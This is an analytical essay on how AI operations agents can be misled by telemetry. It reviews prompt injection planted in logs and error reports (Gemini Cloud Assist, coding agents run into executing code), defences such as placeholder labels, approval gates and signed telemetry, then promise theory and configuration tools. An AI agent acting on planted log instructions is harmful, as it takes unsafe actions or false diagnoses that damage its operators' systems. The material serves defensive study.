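Researchers have found the same weakness in real products. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Tenable found a way to get a malicious prompt into the logs that Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for managing cloud systems, reads and explains. Google has since patched the flaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), the AI security firm Tenet used fake error reports to make widely used coding agents run its code, succeeding 85% of the time. That figure is Tenet's own, and the company has an interest in the problem looking serious. Sentry, whose error-tracking service passed the reports on, called the problem "technically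 not defensible" and added a filter for one particular text.

### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

A filter has to recognise harmful text to block it, and some will always get through. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined input filtering, firmer prompts and output checks. This cut successful attacks by 90.4% but left a residual vulnerability of 8.4%, and an attacker can usually try again.

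The defence that Pasquini and colleagues built, AIOpsShield, doesn't judge the text at all. It takes out whatever outsiders have written, in five steps:

1. A crawler explores the application and lists the places where it accepts input. Engineers can add any that the crawler missed.
2. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends a harmless, unique string to all of those inputs.
3. The tool searches the logs, metrics and traces for the string. Outsiders can fill any field where it turns up.
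4. For each such entry, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. A program tests the template on random strings and returns it for correction if it fails.
5. When the agent later requests telemetry, the tool matches the entries against the templates and replaces outsiders' text with neutral labels, such as "User#12".

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see fifty failed login attempts by one user. Engineers can read the original entries.

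The tool produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks, none succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the defence looks for vulnerable fields with the same crawler and request generator as the attack, so the repeated attacks were likely to reach only fields the defence had already found. The result shows that labels work where a template exists, but not how many fields without templates a more thorough attacker would find.

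The protection depends on every field having a template, since text in a field without one reaches the agent unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's source code. But any software update can add a new error message, so a company would need to repeat the setup as its software changes. Some log entries may also have too little structure for a template, and the protection does not cover false text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool.

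The labels seem to do little harm to the agent's performance. On 12 fault-finding tasks, with three runs of each, an agent succeeded in 18 runs without the defence and 17 with it. However, it failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not show whether the labels made it worse. The faults were wrong port settings and an unregistered database user, which have nothing to do with what a visitor typed. If a username containing an odd character crashes a program, an agent that sees only "User#12" will find it harder to work out why.

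A label has to come from outside the text it describes. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a study in which a check relied on statements of origin inside the tools' output. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes sorting fields by whether the cloud provider or the client fills them, and never using the client's raw text to link events together.

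Another approach leaves the planted text in place but limits the actions it can cause. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on network operations, where planted text led to an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. They then added a gate that allowed a configuration change only if a separate approval record named the same tool, device and change. Unsafe actions fell to zero, and every approved change still went through. The gate works only if nobody has tampered with the approval records. It also can't help if a false diagnosis persuades the person who approves changes.

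Attackers can also falsify telemetry that contains no sentences. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker manipulates the telemetry so that a secure library appears to fail and a malicious one appears to work. Labels would not help, because the false information is in the success and failure counts. However, a digital signature can expose the change if the attacker alters the records after the machine produces them.

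### Altered records and missing records

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a protocol that lets an agent check whether telemetry has changed or gone missing on its way from the machine. A program on each machine numbers its records consecutively and groups them into batches, of 256 by default. It adds a hash of the previous batch to each new one, then signs the new batch. A collector checks the signature, numbering and hash before storing the batch. The collector also periodically sends a signed checkpoint, with the latest record number and hash, to a separate location. An attacker who controls the main storage can't alter the checkpoints there.

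Suppose a machine has sent records 1 to 768 in three batches. If someone changes record 300, the signature on its batch no longer matches. If someone deletes records 257 to 512, the numbering jumps from 256 to 513, and the next batch contains the hash of the missing batch. If someone deletes records 513 to 768, the remaining chain is still valid, and only a checkpoint giving 768 as the latest number reveals the loss. An attacker can therefore delete records newer than the last checkpoint without being detected. He and Yu's cost estimate assumes a checkpoint every 1,024 records, so an attacker could delete up to about a thousand records this way.

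The numbering also helps an agent interpret silence in a log. In an ordinary log, ten minutes without an error message could mean that the service was healthy or that the network dropped the messages. He and Yu's protocol answers each query with a status of complete, gap, truncated or tampered. A complete status means that the signatures are valid, the numbers are consecutive, the hashes link up, the record formats are known, and a checkpoint confirms the end of the range. The query would then have found any error that the trusted program recorded in that period and the collector accepted. With any other status, the agent knows that it can't conclude anything from the silence.

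He and Yu asked agents 60 questions about whether a healthy service had failed while a neighbouring one was in trouble. Agents wrongly suspected the healthy service in 26.7% of cases with ordinary telemetry and in none with the protocol. In 30 further trials, the experimenters made the network drop data. The agent always had a warning, because the status was "gap" in 28 of these trials and "truncated" in the other two.

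They also tampered with stored telemetry 500 times, by altering bits, removing records and cutting off the end, and the protocol detected every case. Detection already follows from the cryptography, so these trials mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly.

The protocol stores free text, such as error messages, separately, and an agent has to request it. Planted instructions misled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 39 of 50 trials with plain text logs, 31 with structured logs, and none with the protocol. The agent never opened the free text in 48 of the 50 protocol trials, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it does.

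He and Yu's results for ordinary logs are also hard to reconcile with those of Pasquini and colleagues. GPT-4o followed planted instructions in 41 of He and Yu's 50 trials with plain text logs, but in none of Pasquini and colleagues' runs with ordinary prompt injections. He and Yu's attacker wanted the agent to report that all was well, which may be easier than getting it to submit a particular repair.

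### Authentic but false

Signatures and hash chains establish only that a record is authentic, meaning that it comes from the holder of the signing key and nobody has changed it since. They do not establish that the record is true, which depends on whether the machine is in the condition the record describes.

When an outsider plants a false explanation in a failed login, the server did receive that text, so the signed record of it is authentic. Signing ordinary logs would therefore not stop Pasquini and colleagues' attack.

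The same is true of an attacker who controls the operating system. Suppose the telemetry program requests the current memory usage from the operating system and receives a false figure. The program records the figure under the next sequence number, adds the record to a batch and signs it with the genuine key. The collector finds nothing wrong, and an agent that queries that period gets the status "complete". If the false figures match what a healthy machine would have sent, the indistinguishability argument still applies.

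An attacker in that position can also keep an event from reaching the telemetry program. The event then never gets a number, so the sequence has no gap. An attacker who steals the key can sign false records without using the program.

He and Yu explicitly exclude compromised machines, stolen keys and events that never reach the program from their guarantee. They prove only that no matching event was "observed and accepted by trusted instrumentation". Shah and Kathrotia set a similar limit for signed logs of an agent's own actions. These logs can reveal tampering, but Shah and Kathrotia assume that the software writing them is honest. To remove that assumption, an agent would need hardware-backed evidence about the signing software.

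Signed telemetry is still useful after an attacker takes over a machine. If the takeover happens at noon and the collector issued a checkpoint at 11:55, the attacker can't rewrite the morning's records without contradicting the checkpoint. An agent can rely on those records as much as it could before the attack, but it has to know when the takeover happened. It can't trust the machine's own records from noon onwards to show that.

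## What can an agent expect from a machine it cannot compel?

A command sent over a network is a request, because the machine at the other end may never receive it, or may acknowledge it and do nothing. Promise theory describes systems made of such machines. An engineer writes down what each part has declared it will do, rather than what it must do, along with who relies on that declaration and who can judge the result.

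### Promises instead of obligations

Promise theory grew out of CFEngine, a 1993 program for configuring large numbers of computers. Most management systems at the time controlled their machines from a central console. CFEngine ran on each computer and applied the organisation's policy locally, and no outside program could force it to read that policy. Bergstra and Burgess (2019) recount in *Promise Theory* that CFEngine had developed mainly by intuition. The idea of promises came in 2004, during a search for a model of how it worked.

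In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) argues that the field relied on control theory and on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, in which a rule might read "the server must restart tonight". In Burgess's view, combining them produced unrealistic models of remote command that worked only for simple controllers.

One practical weakness of obligations is that they come from many places. Suppose the security team requires a server to restart tonight, and the finance team requires it to stay up until the month-end accounts are done. Nothing on the server can settle the conflict, so the two teams have to discuss it. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, argue that promises avoid this problem because each has a single source. If only the server's own promises count, any conflict between them is in one place, where whoever configures the server can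 find it.

The theory's basic rule is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." An agent here is anything that can act or change independently, such as a person, a company, a program or an electronic component. The coloured bands on a resistor promise a certain resistance, so a promise doesn't require a mind. People usually put a server's promises in its documentation, settings or interface.

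Suppose a management console displays "Server 12 will be patched by midnight". The console doesn't control Server 12. It can only send a request, and Server 12 will act on that request only if someone has configured it to. Otherwise, the message means only that the console plans to send a request. The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar fault, since it showed the command sent to the valve and people thought it showed the valve's actual position.

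Some machines can be compelled. For example, a hosting provider can cut the power to a virtual server whatever software it is running. *Promise Theory* handles this by redrawing the boundary so that a party that has absorbed another can make promises for it. The provider is then the party that can promise whether the virtual server has power, which is another reason to send a shutdown request to the provider.

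### Offers, acceptances and impositions

An offer from a sender *S* to a receiver *R* looks like this, where *b*₁ is the content of the promise:

*S* —(+*b*₁)→ *R*

The offer constrains only *S*. To be influenced by it, *R* has to make a promise of its own, to accept some content *b*₂:

*R* —(−*b*₂)→ *S*

Only the overlap, *b*₁ ∩ *b*₂, can pass from *S* to *R*. Suppose an agent offers a server updates for its operating system and its database on any night of the week, but the server's settings allow only operating-system updates at weekends. The overlap is operating-system updates at weekends, so a database update sent on Sunday has no effect. Even an update within the overlap may not go through, because either side may fail to keep its promise.

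It is dangerous for a machine to accept only part of a request without reporting it. The ChEMBL database, for example, ignored a misnamed filter and in effect accepted only the rest of the query, but its reply didn't indicate which part it had accepted.

Similarly, an observer learns something about a machine only if the machine reveals it and the observer examines it. *Promise Theory* concludes that a test can find faults only in the behaviour it measures. For example, a health check that requests a website's home page will pass on a server whose backups stopped a month ago.

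An imposition is an attempt to make another party do something it hasn't agreed to. Burgess compares it to throwing someone a ball without arranging it first, and considers impositions generally ineffective. An administrator's "reboot" command works only because the machine already accepts logins from that account and commands from that login, so the same command does nothing if the password expires.

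A promise can also depend on a condition. The notation +*b*|*c* means "*b*, if *c*", for example "install the patch if it arrives". This promise alone is too weak to assess, because a server that never receives the patch has not broken it. The server must also promise to accept the patch from somebody, which is written −*c*. Burgess abbreviates the two promises together as *b*(*c*).

### Assessment

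An assessment, written α_O(π), is observer *O*'s judgement of whether another party kept promise π. It can rest on measurements, on other parties' reports or on very little, and two observers can disagree. Suppose a server has promised to install a patch. Its package manager lists the new version, so the server's owner counts the promise as kept. But nobody has restarted the program, so a security scanner finds the old version still running in memory, and the security team counts the promise as broken.

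The theory has no higher authority to settle whether a promise was kept. Bergstra and Burgess count a promise as kept "in absolute terms" only if everyone who knows of it agrees that it was. This is a sensible account of how organisations argue about whether a job is done, but it is less useful for security, because an attacker can exploit the old program regardless of what anyone has concluded about it.

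The theory allows for lying. A deception is a promise combined with a hidden intention that is incompatible with it, and according to *Promise Theory*, only the deceiver can detect it in general. Burgess calls assessment every agent's "semantic vulnerability" because an agent makes its decisions at that point and others can manipulate them. The log entries that Pasquini and colleagues planted worked this way. They changed only the evidence on the server that the agent would use to assess it.

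### A patch sent through an intermediary

Suppose an AI agent has to patch a server that it can reach only through the company's deployment service. Burgess's general pattern for delivery through one intermediary has four offers, each with a matching acceptance, shown in the first four rows below. The pattern ends at delivery, so installing the patch and reporting the result take two more offers.

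| Offer | Matching acceptance | Who has direct evidence of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent → server: supply the patch through the service | Server → agent: accept a patch supplied that way | Server and service |
| Agent → service: hand over the patch | Service → agent: take the patch | Agent and service |
| Service → agent: deliver the patch to the server | Agent → service: use that delivery | Service and server |
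| Service → server: deliver what the agent handed over | Server → service: accept the delivery | Service and server |
| Server → agent: install the patch once it arrives | Agent → server: rely on that installation | Server |
| Server → agent: report the version it is running | Agent → server: read the report | Agent, for the report's arrival; server, for its truth |

The first offer is written Agent —(+*E*(*P*))→ Server, where *E* is the server having the patch and *P* is the service's delivery. The brackets around *P* show that the agent's promise depends on the service's.

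Any party that knows of these promises may assess them, but the agent can directly confirm only that it handed over the patch and that a report came back. For everything else, including whether the server is now safe, it depends on the other two parties' reports.

The fifth row is easy to overlook. Many servers download updates automatically but install them only when somebody approves a restart. An agent that sees "delivered" and records "patched" is wrongly treating the download as a promise to install.

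A promise made to an intermediary does not carry over to the party beyond it. The service relaying the agent's patch could pass it on intact or substitute another, and *Promise Theory* notes that the receiver cannot tell which has happened. Promises alone don't fix this, but the server can detect a substitute if the software's maker has signed the patch and the server already holds the right public key.

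Longer chains are worse, because the agent has no contact with the later intermediaries. If the first one misreports what the second has promised, the agent can't detect it. Burgess proposes that every intermediary also make promises directly to the agent, though people often trust the chain instead because of the effort of tracking all those promises.

Burgess and *Promise Theory* both state that the number of promises needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, *N*. The book gives the number as 4*N*(*N* + 1), which is 8 for one intermediary and 48 for three. But its list for three contains only 20 promises, made up of ten offers and ten acceptances. That fits 6*N* + 2, which grows linearly. The number does grow with the square of *N* if every party makes promises to every other, as Burgess prescribes when trust is minimal.

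In the "fire and forget" alternative, each party pushes the patch to the next and asks for no assurance. If one step fails, the sender doesn't find out, and somebody has to restart the sequence. Standing promises take more work to set up, but they remain in force after a failure, so each party keeps trying to do its part.

### The Downstream Principle

In a chain of promises, influence flows from the provider (upstream) to whoever relies on it (downstream). Burgess's Downstream Principle is that the party receiving a promise has the final power over the outcome. A server receiving a patch can refuse it even if the agent and the service have done everything right. When the server reports back, the agent is downstream and decides whether to believe the report.

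That power brings responsibility. According to Burgess, if a provider breaks a promise, the party downstream has only its own policy to blame, because it could have found a second provider or planned for the failure. *Promise Theory* presents this as a point about cause and effect, separate from moral blame. The supplier of a faulty patch may still be negligent, but only those who rely on the patch can prepare for its failure.

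The agent in the patch example would therefore go through the table and ask what happens if each promise fails. The version report is the weakest point, so the agent might arrange for another machine to probe the server over the network to see which version responds. It might also keep customer traffic away from the server until the report and the probe agree. That protects customers even if the server never installs the patch, as long as whatever directs the traffic keeps its own promises.

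A second source helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first. In one of the book's examples, a recipient uses two providers, one of which depends on suppliers further upstream. The recipient can do nothing about those suppliers except have another provider ready. If both providers turned out to depend on the same supplier, the recipient would have two promises and a single point of failure. (How many independent sources an agent needs is a separate calculation.)

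Burgess accepts that sometimes no second source exists, and says that a party that must rely on one promise has in effect given up its independence. The agent can still decide how much to risk on that promise. It might postpone an irreversible step, such as deleting the backup made before the patch.

### How often to check

Checking costs effort, and Burgess offers a formula for how much of it to do. V_S is the receiver's assessment of how reliably the sender will deliver. V_R is the receiver's assessment of its own effort in accepting, which acts as the yardstick. The gap between them has to go somewhere, either into checking or into risk that the receiver chooses to accept:

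V_R − V_S = ½ρv² + risk

Here v is the rate of checking, and ρ is a weight for how involved the receiver is. The term ½ρv² has the same form as kinetic energy in physics. Solving for v gives:

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ)

When V_R = 10, V_S = 2 and ρ = 1, a receiver that accepts no risk checks at a rate of v = √16 = 4. If it accepts a risk of 6, the rate falls to v = √4 = 2. Halving the rate cuts the checking term from 8 to 2, and the accepted risk accounts for the other 6. If V_S rises to 10, the receiver stops checking.

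It is reasonable to check an unreliable machine more often, as people do with unreliable suppliers, but this helps only if each check has some chance of finding a problem. If each check independently has a one-in-five chance of exposing a broken promise, ten checks will expose it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and twenty with about 99%. If an attacker forges every reply, the chance is zero however often the agent checks, by the indistinguishability argument.

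Consistent forgery can even lower the rate at which the agent checks a machine. V_S depends on the sender's record as the receiver sees it, and a run of perfectly forged replies improves that record. In the example with no accepted risk, the checking rate falls from 4 to 2 if V_S rises from 2 to 8.

Burgess does not answer this objection directly, but warns that assessments are the main target for manipulation and advises paying close attention to how an agent makes them. A defender could fairly add that the formula only determines how much effort to spend, not what counts as a check. But the agent then has to look outside the theory for evidence the machine cannot fake.

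The units are another difficulty. A rate of 4 could mean four checks an hour or four a year, and V_R and V_S have no natural scale. Burgess replies that the units cancel in ratios and that only the relative tempo matters. For two servers with the same ρ and gaps of 8 and 2, the agent should check the first twice as often as the second, but it must score both on the same scale. Burgess says simple technical systems often have to start from a 50–50 guess and adjust it later.

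The formula also has no term for how fast the machine's condition changes, although Burgess discusses this elsewhere in the paper. According to the sampling theorem, an observer can reconstruct a signal completely only by sampling it at more than twice its highest frequency. A disk that can fill in ten minutes needs frequent checks even if its reports have always been accurate. A defender of the formula could include the speed of change in ρ, which Burgess defines only loosely.

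### What the theory adds and what remains in dispute

Recording a machine's promise doesn't ensure that the machine will keep it. *Promise Theory* describes promises as a way to reduce uncertainty without offering guarantees, and its preface says its authors found no satisfactory logic of promises. Even a complete list of promises is not enough to prove that the server will end up patched.

Enforcement also depends on promises. A firewall that cuts off unpatched servers works only if it behaves as its makers declared. Relying on it may still be an improvement if the agent has better reason to trust the firewall than the servers.

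The theory is most useful before the usual methods of distributed computing apply. Those methods generally start from a protocol, a set of rules that every correct machine follows, and are used to analyze what happens when some machines crash or send false messages. Often nobody in a company has established whether the server's owner agreed to automatic patches, or whose report counts as proof. Listing offers and acceptances exposes those gaps, and the same notation covers machines, people and contracts. The idea that each observer has only a partial view is less distinctive, since Moses's account of knowledge already includes it, along with theorems.

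There is little evidence that the theory improves real systems. Burgess cites CFEngine's use in data centres around the world as proof that autonomous agents can run on a massive scale. But CFEngine predates the theory by about a decade, so its success is better evidence for local control than for the theory that later described it.

The longest-running dispute is over obligations. Bergstra and Burgess use "obligationism" for the view that the obligation a promise creates captures everything in the promise, which would make a separate theory of promises redundant. They acknowledge that logicians have studied obligations for more than fifty years and that laws consist of them. But they reply that some promises are lies and others concern the past, such as a promise that somebody has fed the cat, and an obligation to act explains neither. They make an exception for a witness's promise to tell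 a court the truth, which may be impossible to understand fully without the idea of obligation.

Bergstra and Burgess's claim that promises, unlike obligations, cannot conflict is harder to defend. They limit it to cases where each party controls what it promises. Two programs might each promise to store a 10-gigabyte backup on a shared disk that has room for only one. On Bergstra and Burgess's account, at least one program lacked the control it appeared to have, and others should now trust it less. But an agent relying on both programs may learn this only when the second backup fails.

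## What does a desired-state tool guarantee when the state it reads is false?

CFEngine, the program that gave rise to promise theory, takes a description of a machine's desired state and makes the changes needed to reach it. For example, an administrator writes that the web server should be installed and running, and the tool chooses the commands. Puppet and Ansible do the same, mainly for software on individual machines. Terraform does it for cloud resources such as servers and networks, and Kubernetes controllers do it for programs that run across a cluster of machines.

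All these tools use the same loop:

1. Read the current state.
2. Compare it with the desired state.
3. Repair any difference.
4. Repeat, either on a schedule, after a change, or when somebody runs the tool again.

Desired-state tools differ in where they get their information about a system's state. *μPuppet* (Fu, Perera and colleagues, 2016) describes how Puppet does this. A program on the managed machine sends a server facts about the machine, such as the name of its operating system. The server uses these facts to compile a catalogue of the files, packages, accounts and services that the machine should have. The program then applies the catalogue and reports success or failure.

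The facts, the comparison and the final report all come from the managed machine. If that machine misreports its operating system, it gets the wrong catalogue. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the remote-login package is called "ssh" on Debian and "openssh-server" on Red Hat.

CFEngine also reads the state on the machine itself. Ansible usually connects from another computer, but it runs its checks on the managed machine, so it has the same weakness. Kubernetes controllers read a shared data store, and Terraform combines its own record with data from the cloud provider.

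### Idempotence and convergence

Let *s* be a machine's actual state and *f*(*s*) its state after one run of a tool. The tool is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*, so a second run changes nothing. It is convergent if repeated runs bring the machine from any permitted starting state to the desired state *s**, and further runs keep it there, so *f*(*s**) = *s**. Burgess calls the first condition an attractor and the second a fixed point.

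Idempotence and convergence don't imply each other. An operation that does nothing has *f*(*s*) = *s*, so it is idempotent, but it never repairs anything. A tool that should keep three web servers running might start at most one missing server per run. From zero servers it goes to one, then two, then three, and stays there. It is convergent but not idempotent, because *f*(0) = 1 and *f*(*f*(0)) = 2.

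*On system rollback and totalised fields* (Burgess and Couch, 2021) shows why setting a value is safer to repeat than adjusting one. A relative change adds something to a setting *X*. Sending "add two servers" twice adds four, unless the request carries an idempotency key that lets the receiver recognise the repeat. An absolute change sets *X* to a chosen value *q*. Burgess and Couch write it as a matrix with rows (0, *q*) and (0, 1) acting on a column that contains *X* and 1, so the new value is 0·*X* + *q* = *q*, whatever *X* was before.

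The zero erases the old value, so the result is *q* whatever *X* was, and applying the change again still gives *q*. The operation is therefore idempotent and convergent. Nobody can undo the change without a saved copy of *X*, because *q* contains no trace of it.

An absolute change doesn't read *X*, so a false report about *X* can't mislead it. But rewriting every file and reinstalling every package on each run would be slow and would interrupt services, so desired-state tools generally read first. If *r* is the reported state, one run does this:

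*F*(*s*) = *s* if *r* = *s**, and repair(*s*) otherwise.

If the machine always reports *r* = *s**, then *F*(*s*) = *s* for every *s*, so the tool does nothing but still passes a test for idempotence. Writing without reading first would avoid this, but the tool would still depend on the machine to carry out the write.

A policy also does not define the desired state *s** exactly. *On the theory of system administration* (Burgess, 2000) proves that a sufficiently complete policy specifies an ideal state only on average, because users constantly change the system. The proof requires the policy to change much more slowly than users' behaviour, over weeks or months rather than hours. An incomplete policy determines only part of the state. Averaging removes random measurement errors but does not correct a constant false reading.

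### One rule and four reports

Suppose a desired-state tool runs every half hour on a backup server. Its rule is that the backup disk must hold a file system and be mounted, meaning attached to a folder where programs can use it. If the disk has no file system, the tool formats it, which erases anything already there. If the disk isn't mounted, the tool mounts it.

| Report | Actual state | What the tool does | Result |
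|---|---|---|---|
| True | Disk is new and blank | Formats and mounts it | Backups work, and later runs change nothing |
| False "already correct" | Disk is new and blank | Nothing | Backups fail or fill up the wrong disk |
| False "missing" | Disk holds a year of backups | Formats it | A year of backups lost |
| Extra change not reported | Disk is correct, but an intruder has added a job that copies every backup elsewhere | Nothing | The theft continues |

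The false "already correct" report leaves a fault in place, and the company may not find out until it needs a backup. The false "missing" report is worse because the repair does the damage. In the last case, the rule covers only the disk, and everything the server reports about the disk may be true. The administrator could add a rule against unknown jobs, but an attacker who controls the operating system can hide the job from that check too.

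Running the tool repeatedly doesn't help if the report is false in the same way each time. A blank disk stays blank if it is always reported as "already correct". If the report is always a false "missing", the tool formats the disk again on every run, erasing whatever the server had backed up in the previous half hour.

If reading errors are occasional and independent, running the tool repeatedly makes it more likely to detect a blank disk, but also more likely to erase a full one. Suppose one reading in ten wrongly reports a blank disk as correct. The chance that three runs in a row miss the fault is one in a thousand. But the tool erases a full disk the first time a reading wrongly reports it as blank. Even if this happens only once in 10,000 readings, a tool that takes 17,520 readings a year has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁵²⁰) of at least one such error in that time.

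The possible-states test suggests ordering a new disk and keeping the old one instead of formatting it. Formatting is safe only if the old disk is blank, but keeping it loses no data in either state. If the report was false, the company has paid for a disk it didn't need.

### Can a program check a configuration in advance?

A configuration can fail even when every report is true. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) gives the example of a Puppet configuration that copies a file and then deletes the original. The second run always fails because the original is gone.

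In another of their examples, a configuration requires the Perl language to be absent and the Go compiler to be present. On Ubuntu 14.04, Go depends on Perl, so no machine can satisfy both requirements. Suppose both are installed and the configuration deals with Perl first. Puppet checks which packages are present before it issues any commands, so it correctly records that Go is already installed. It then removes Perl, which also removes Go and makes that record false. On the next run, Puppet finds Perl absent and installs Go, which brings Perl back. Further runs would keep alternating between the two states.

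Rehearsal is a program that looks for such faults before anyone applies the configuration. It translates each Puppet resource, such as a package or a user account, into a short program that creates, copies, deletes and tests files. Puppet may apply resources in any order that the configuration doesn't rule out, so an automated solver searches for a starting file system from which two permitted orders give different results. If there is none, the configuration is deterministic, and Rehearsal can treat it as a single program. It then checks whether the configuration is idempotent, meaning that running this program twice gives the same result as running it once, from every starting file system.

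Shambaugh and colleagues tested 13 configurations from public collections. Six had ordering bugs, including one that nobody had discovered before. Most of the six lacked a stated dependency between a package and its configuration file, so Puppet might try to write the file before the package had created the folder for it. After the team fixed the bugs, all six passed Rehearsal's checks for determinism and idempotence. Each determinism check took less than two seconds with all of Rehearsal's shortcuts turned on.

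The figure of six in 13 doesn't show how common these bugs are, because the sample was small and left out configurations with embedded shell scripts, which Rehearsal can't analyse. Rehearsal can also miss files that a package's installation script creates, and it counts a configuration that fails on every machine as deterministic.

Twenty independent resources can be applied in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts* (2016) reduces the work by checking resources in pairs for a compatibility property called preservation. If all 190 pairs of those 20 resources have the property, the whole configuration converges.

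Rehearsal's guarantee covers every starting file system, but it doesn't cover a machine that gives false reports about its files. When a resource tests whether a file exists, Rehearsal's model takes the answer directly from the file system. On a real machine, the answer comes from the operating system, where a rootkit can falsify it.

### Does the order of changes matter?

A dispute about convergence in 2002 was already about ordering. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) sorts ways of managing machines into three kinds. Under divergence, machines drift away from any common baseline. Under convergence, a tool moves them towards a partial description of how they should be. Under congruence, each machine's disk matches a complete description, apart from user data and logs. Traugott and Brown predict that the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically is always to make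 the same changes on both in the same order.

Traugott and Brown argue against relying on convergence, first because a convergent tool usually manages little of the disk, often a few hundred files or fewer. Differences elsewhere may be harmless now but cause a later change to fail, and nobody can rule this out without knowing all the later changes. The tool also runs on the machine it is changing, so a change can affect the tool itself. If CFEngine upgrades itself from version 1 to version 2 and fetches the new configuration before the new program, the old program can't read its instructions. Traugott and Brown therefore test a sequence of changes on a spare machine and replay exactly that sequence on the live ones.

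One of Traugott and Brown's examples resembles the loss of Gupta's files. A colleague wanted to disconnect a shared folder of source code, empty the local folder underneath and reconnect the shared one. The first command failed because the folder was in use. The colleague's pager then went off, and after the interruption the colleague ran the next command, which deleted the developers' source code. There had been no backup for some time. Traugott and Brown conclude that a tool should stop at the first error. That would have prevented this loss because the computer reported the failure, but it can't help when a failed command reports success.

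Burgess and Couch challenge the idea that repeating a sequence of changes gives a predictable result. They distinguish a journal, which lists the changes somebody intended, from a history, which contains every change that happened. They prove that the same journal produces the same final state on two machines only if both start in the same state and nothing else changes them. Real machines don't meet the second condition. If an administrator removes a firewall and later restores it, the journal implies that the machine is as it was before, even if a virus got in while the firewall was down. In *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, Burgess calls ordered control fragile because it depends on the starting state instead of the end state.

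*Seeking Closure in an Open World* (Couch, Hart and colleagues, 2003) limits what has to be predictable. It proposes defining a web server's correct behaviour by a finite set of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it returns a given page, and ignoring differences on the disk that don't affect the results. It also proposes giving each configuration file a program that makes all changes to it and keeps its entries sorted, so that the order of independent changes has no effect.

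Traugott and Brown had already rejected behavioural tests as insufficient, because two machines that pass the same tests today may respond differently to next year's upgrade. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that every change needs a fixed place in a sequence. Shambaugh and colleagues fixed their six configurations without putting every resource into a single order. They also show that unnecessary ordering causes its own failures. If one module installs the tool m4 before make and another installs make before m4, Puppet can't use the two modules together. Their results support the narrower claim that order matters between changes that affect each other.

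The evidence on cost is weaker. Traugott and Brown calculate that most organisations would recover the cost of switching to congruence within eight months, and they say this matches their experience with real conversions. But the calculation compares congruence with manual administration, so it doesn't show that congruence is cheaper than convergence. They also promote their own tool, ISconf, as the only specifically congruent tool they know of in production use.

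Convergent and congruent tools can both fail when a report is false. A convergent tool relies on a reading of the machine's current state, while a congruent tool relies on a list of completed changes, which Traugott and Brown keep on the machine's own disk. If that list wrongly includes a security patch, the tool skips the patch. However, replaying the whole journal on a newly installed machine doesn't depend on any report about the old one, as long as the installation actually starts from a clean disk.

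### A proof about the data store

Kubernetes stores its description of a cluster as objects in a shared data store, and its controllers read and change those objects. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, set out to prove that a controller eventually reaches the desired state and stays there. They write the property like this:

∀*d*. □(□desire(*d*) ⇒ ◇□match(*d*))

Here *d* is a description of the desired state, □ means "from now on" and ◇ means "at some point". In words, if the desired state stops changing at *d*, the cluster will eventually match *d* and keep matching it.

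A bug in an existing controller shows what the property rules out. To set up ZooKeeper, a service that helps other programs coordinate, the controller creates a network service, then a configuration, then a group of servers. Its code checks whether the network service exists and, if not, creates both the network service and the configuration. If the controller crashes after creating the first but before creating the second, it restarts, finds the network service and skips both steps, so it never creates the configuration, however often the loop runs. The controller reads the state correctly, but its code treats the existence of one object as proof that another exists.

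Sun and colleagues used Anvil, their framework for writing and checking controllers, to build controllers for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the log collector FluentBit, and proved that all three have the property. Their proof shows that the controller's surroundings eventually settle down, and that the controller then reaches the desired state from any state it might be in. Later, 993 functional tests found one bug and 854 crash tests found none.

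The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The controller may crash and its requests may fail any number of times, but these faults eventually stop.
- Other components eventually get a chance to act, and competing controllers eventually stop interfering.
- The model correctly describes the data store's interface and the rest of the controller's surroundings.
- The proof checker, compiler and operating system work correctly.

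The theorem also depends on the meaning of "match". For ZooKeeper, match(*d*) requires the right objects to exist in the data store, with the right contents, including the requested number of servers. It doesn't require any of those servers to answer a request. If a compromised machine reports that its ZooKeeper server is healthy, the data store can match the description while the service is down. The theorem still holds because it is about the store's contents. It also doesn't limit how long the controller can take to reach the desired state.

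Controllers also have trouble with ordinary errors in what they read. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presents Sieve, a tool that disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate. It found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. Sun and colleagues examined bugs found by Sieve and another testing tool, and concluded that their property would rule out 70 of them, or 69%. *Garen* (2026) analyses 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers worked from inconsistent states. Many remain unresolved, and maintainers often rejected proposed fixes that would have slowed the software or broken compatibility with older versions. (Preventing a true reading from going out of date before the controller acts is a separate problem.)

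### Terraform's recorded state

Terraform keeps its own record, called the state, which links each item in the configuration to a real object. For example, it might link the item "orders database" to a particular database in the company's cloud account. The configuration can't provide this link by itself, because several databases in the account may fit the description. On a normal run, Terraform queries the cloud provider about each object in the record, compares the results with the configuration and lists the changes it proposes. If someone approves the list, Terraform makes the changes and updates the record.

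Reading a server's size, disks and network connections from the provider is safer than reading them from the server itself, because an attacker who controls the server's operating system can't alter what the provider reports about them. But the provider usually reports little about the software running on the server.

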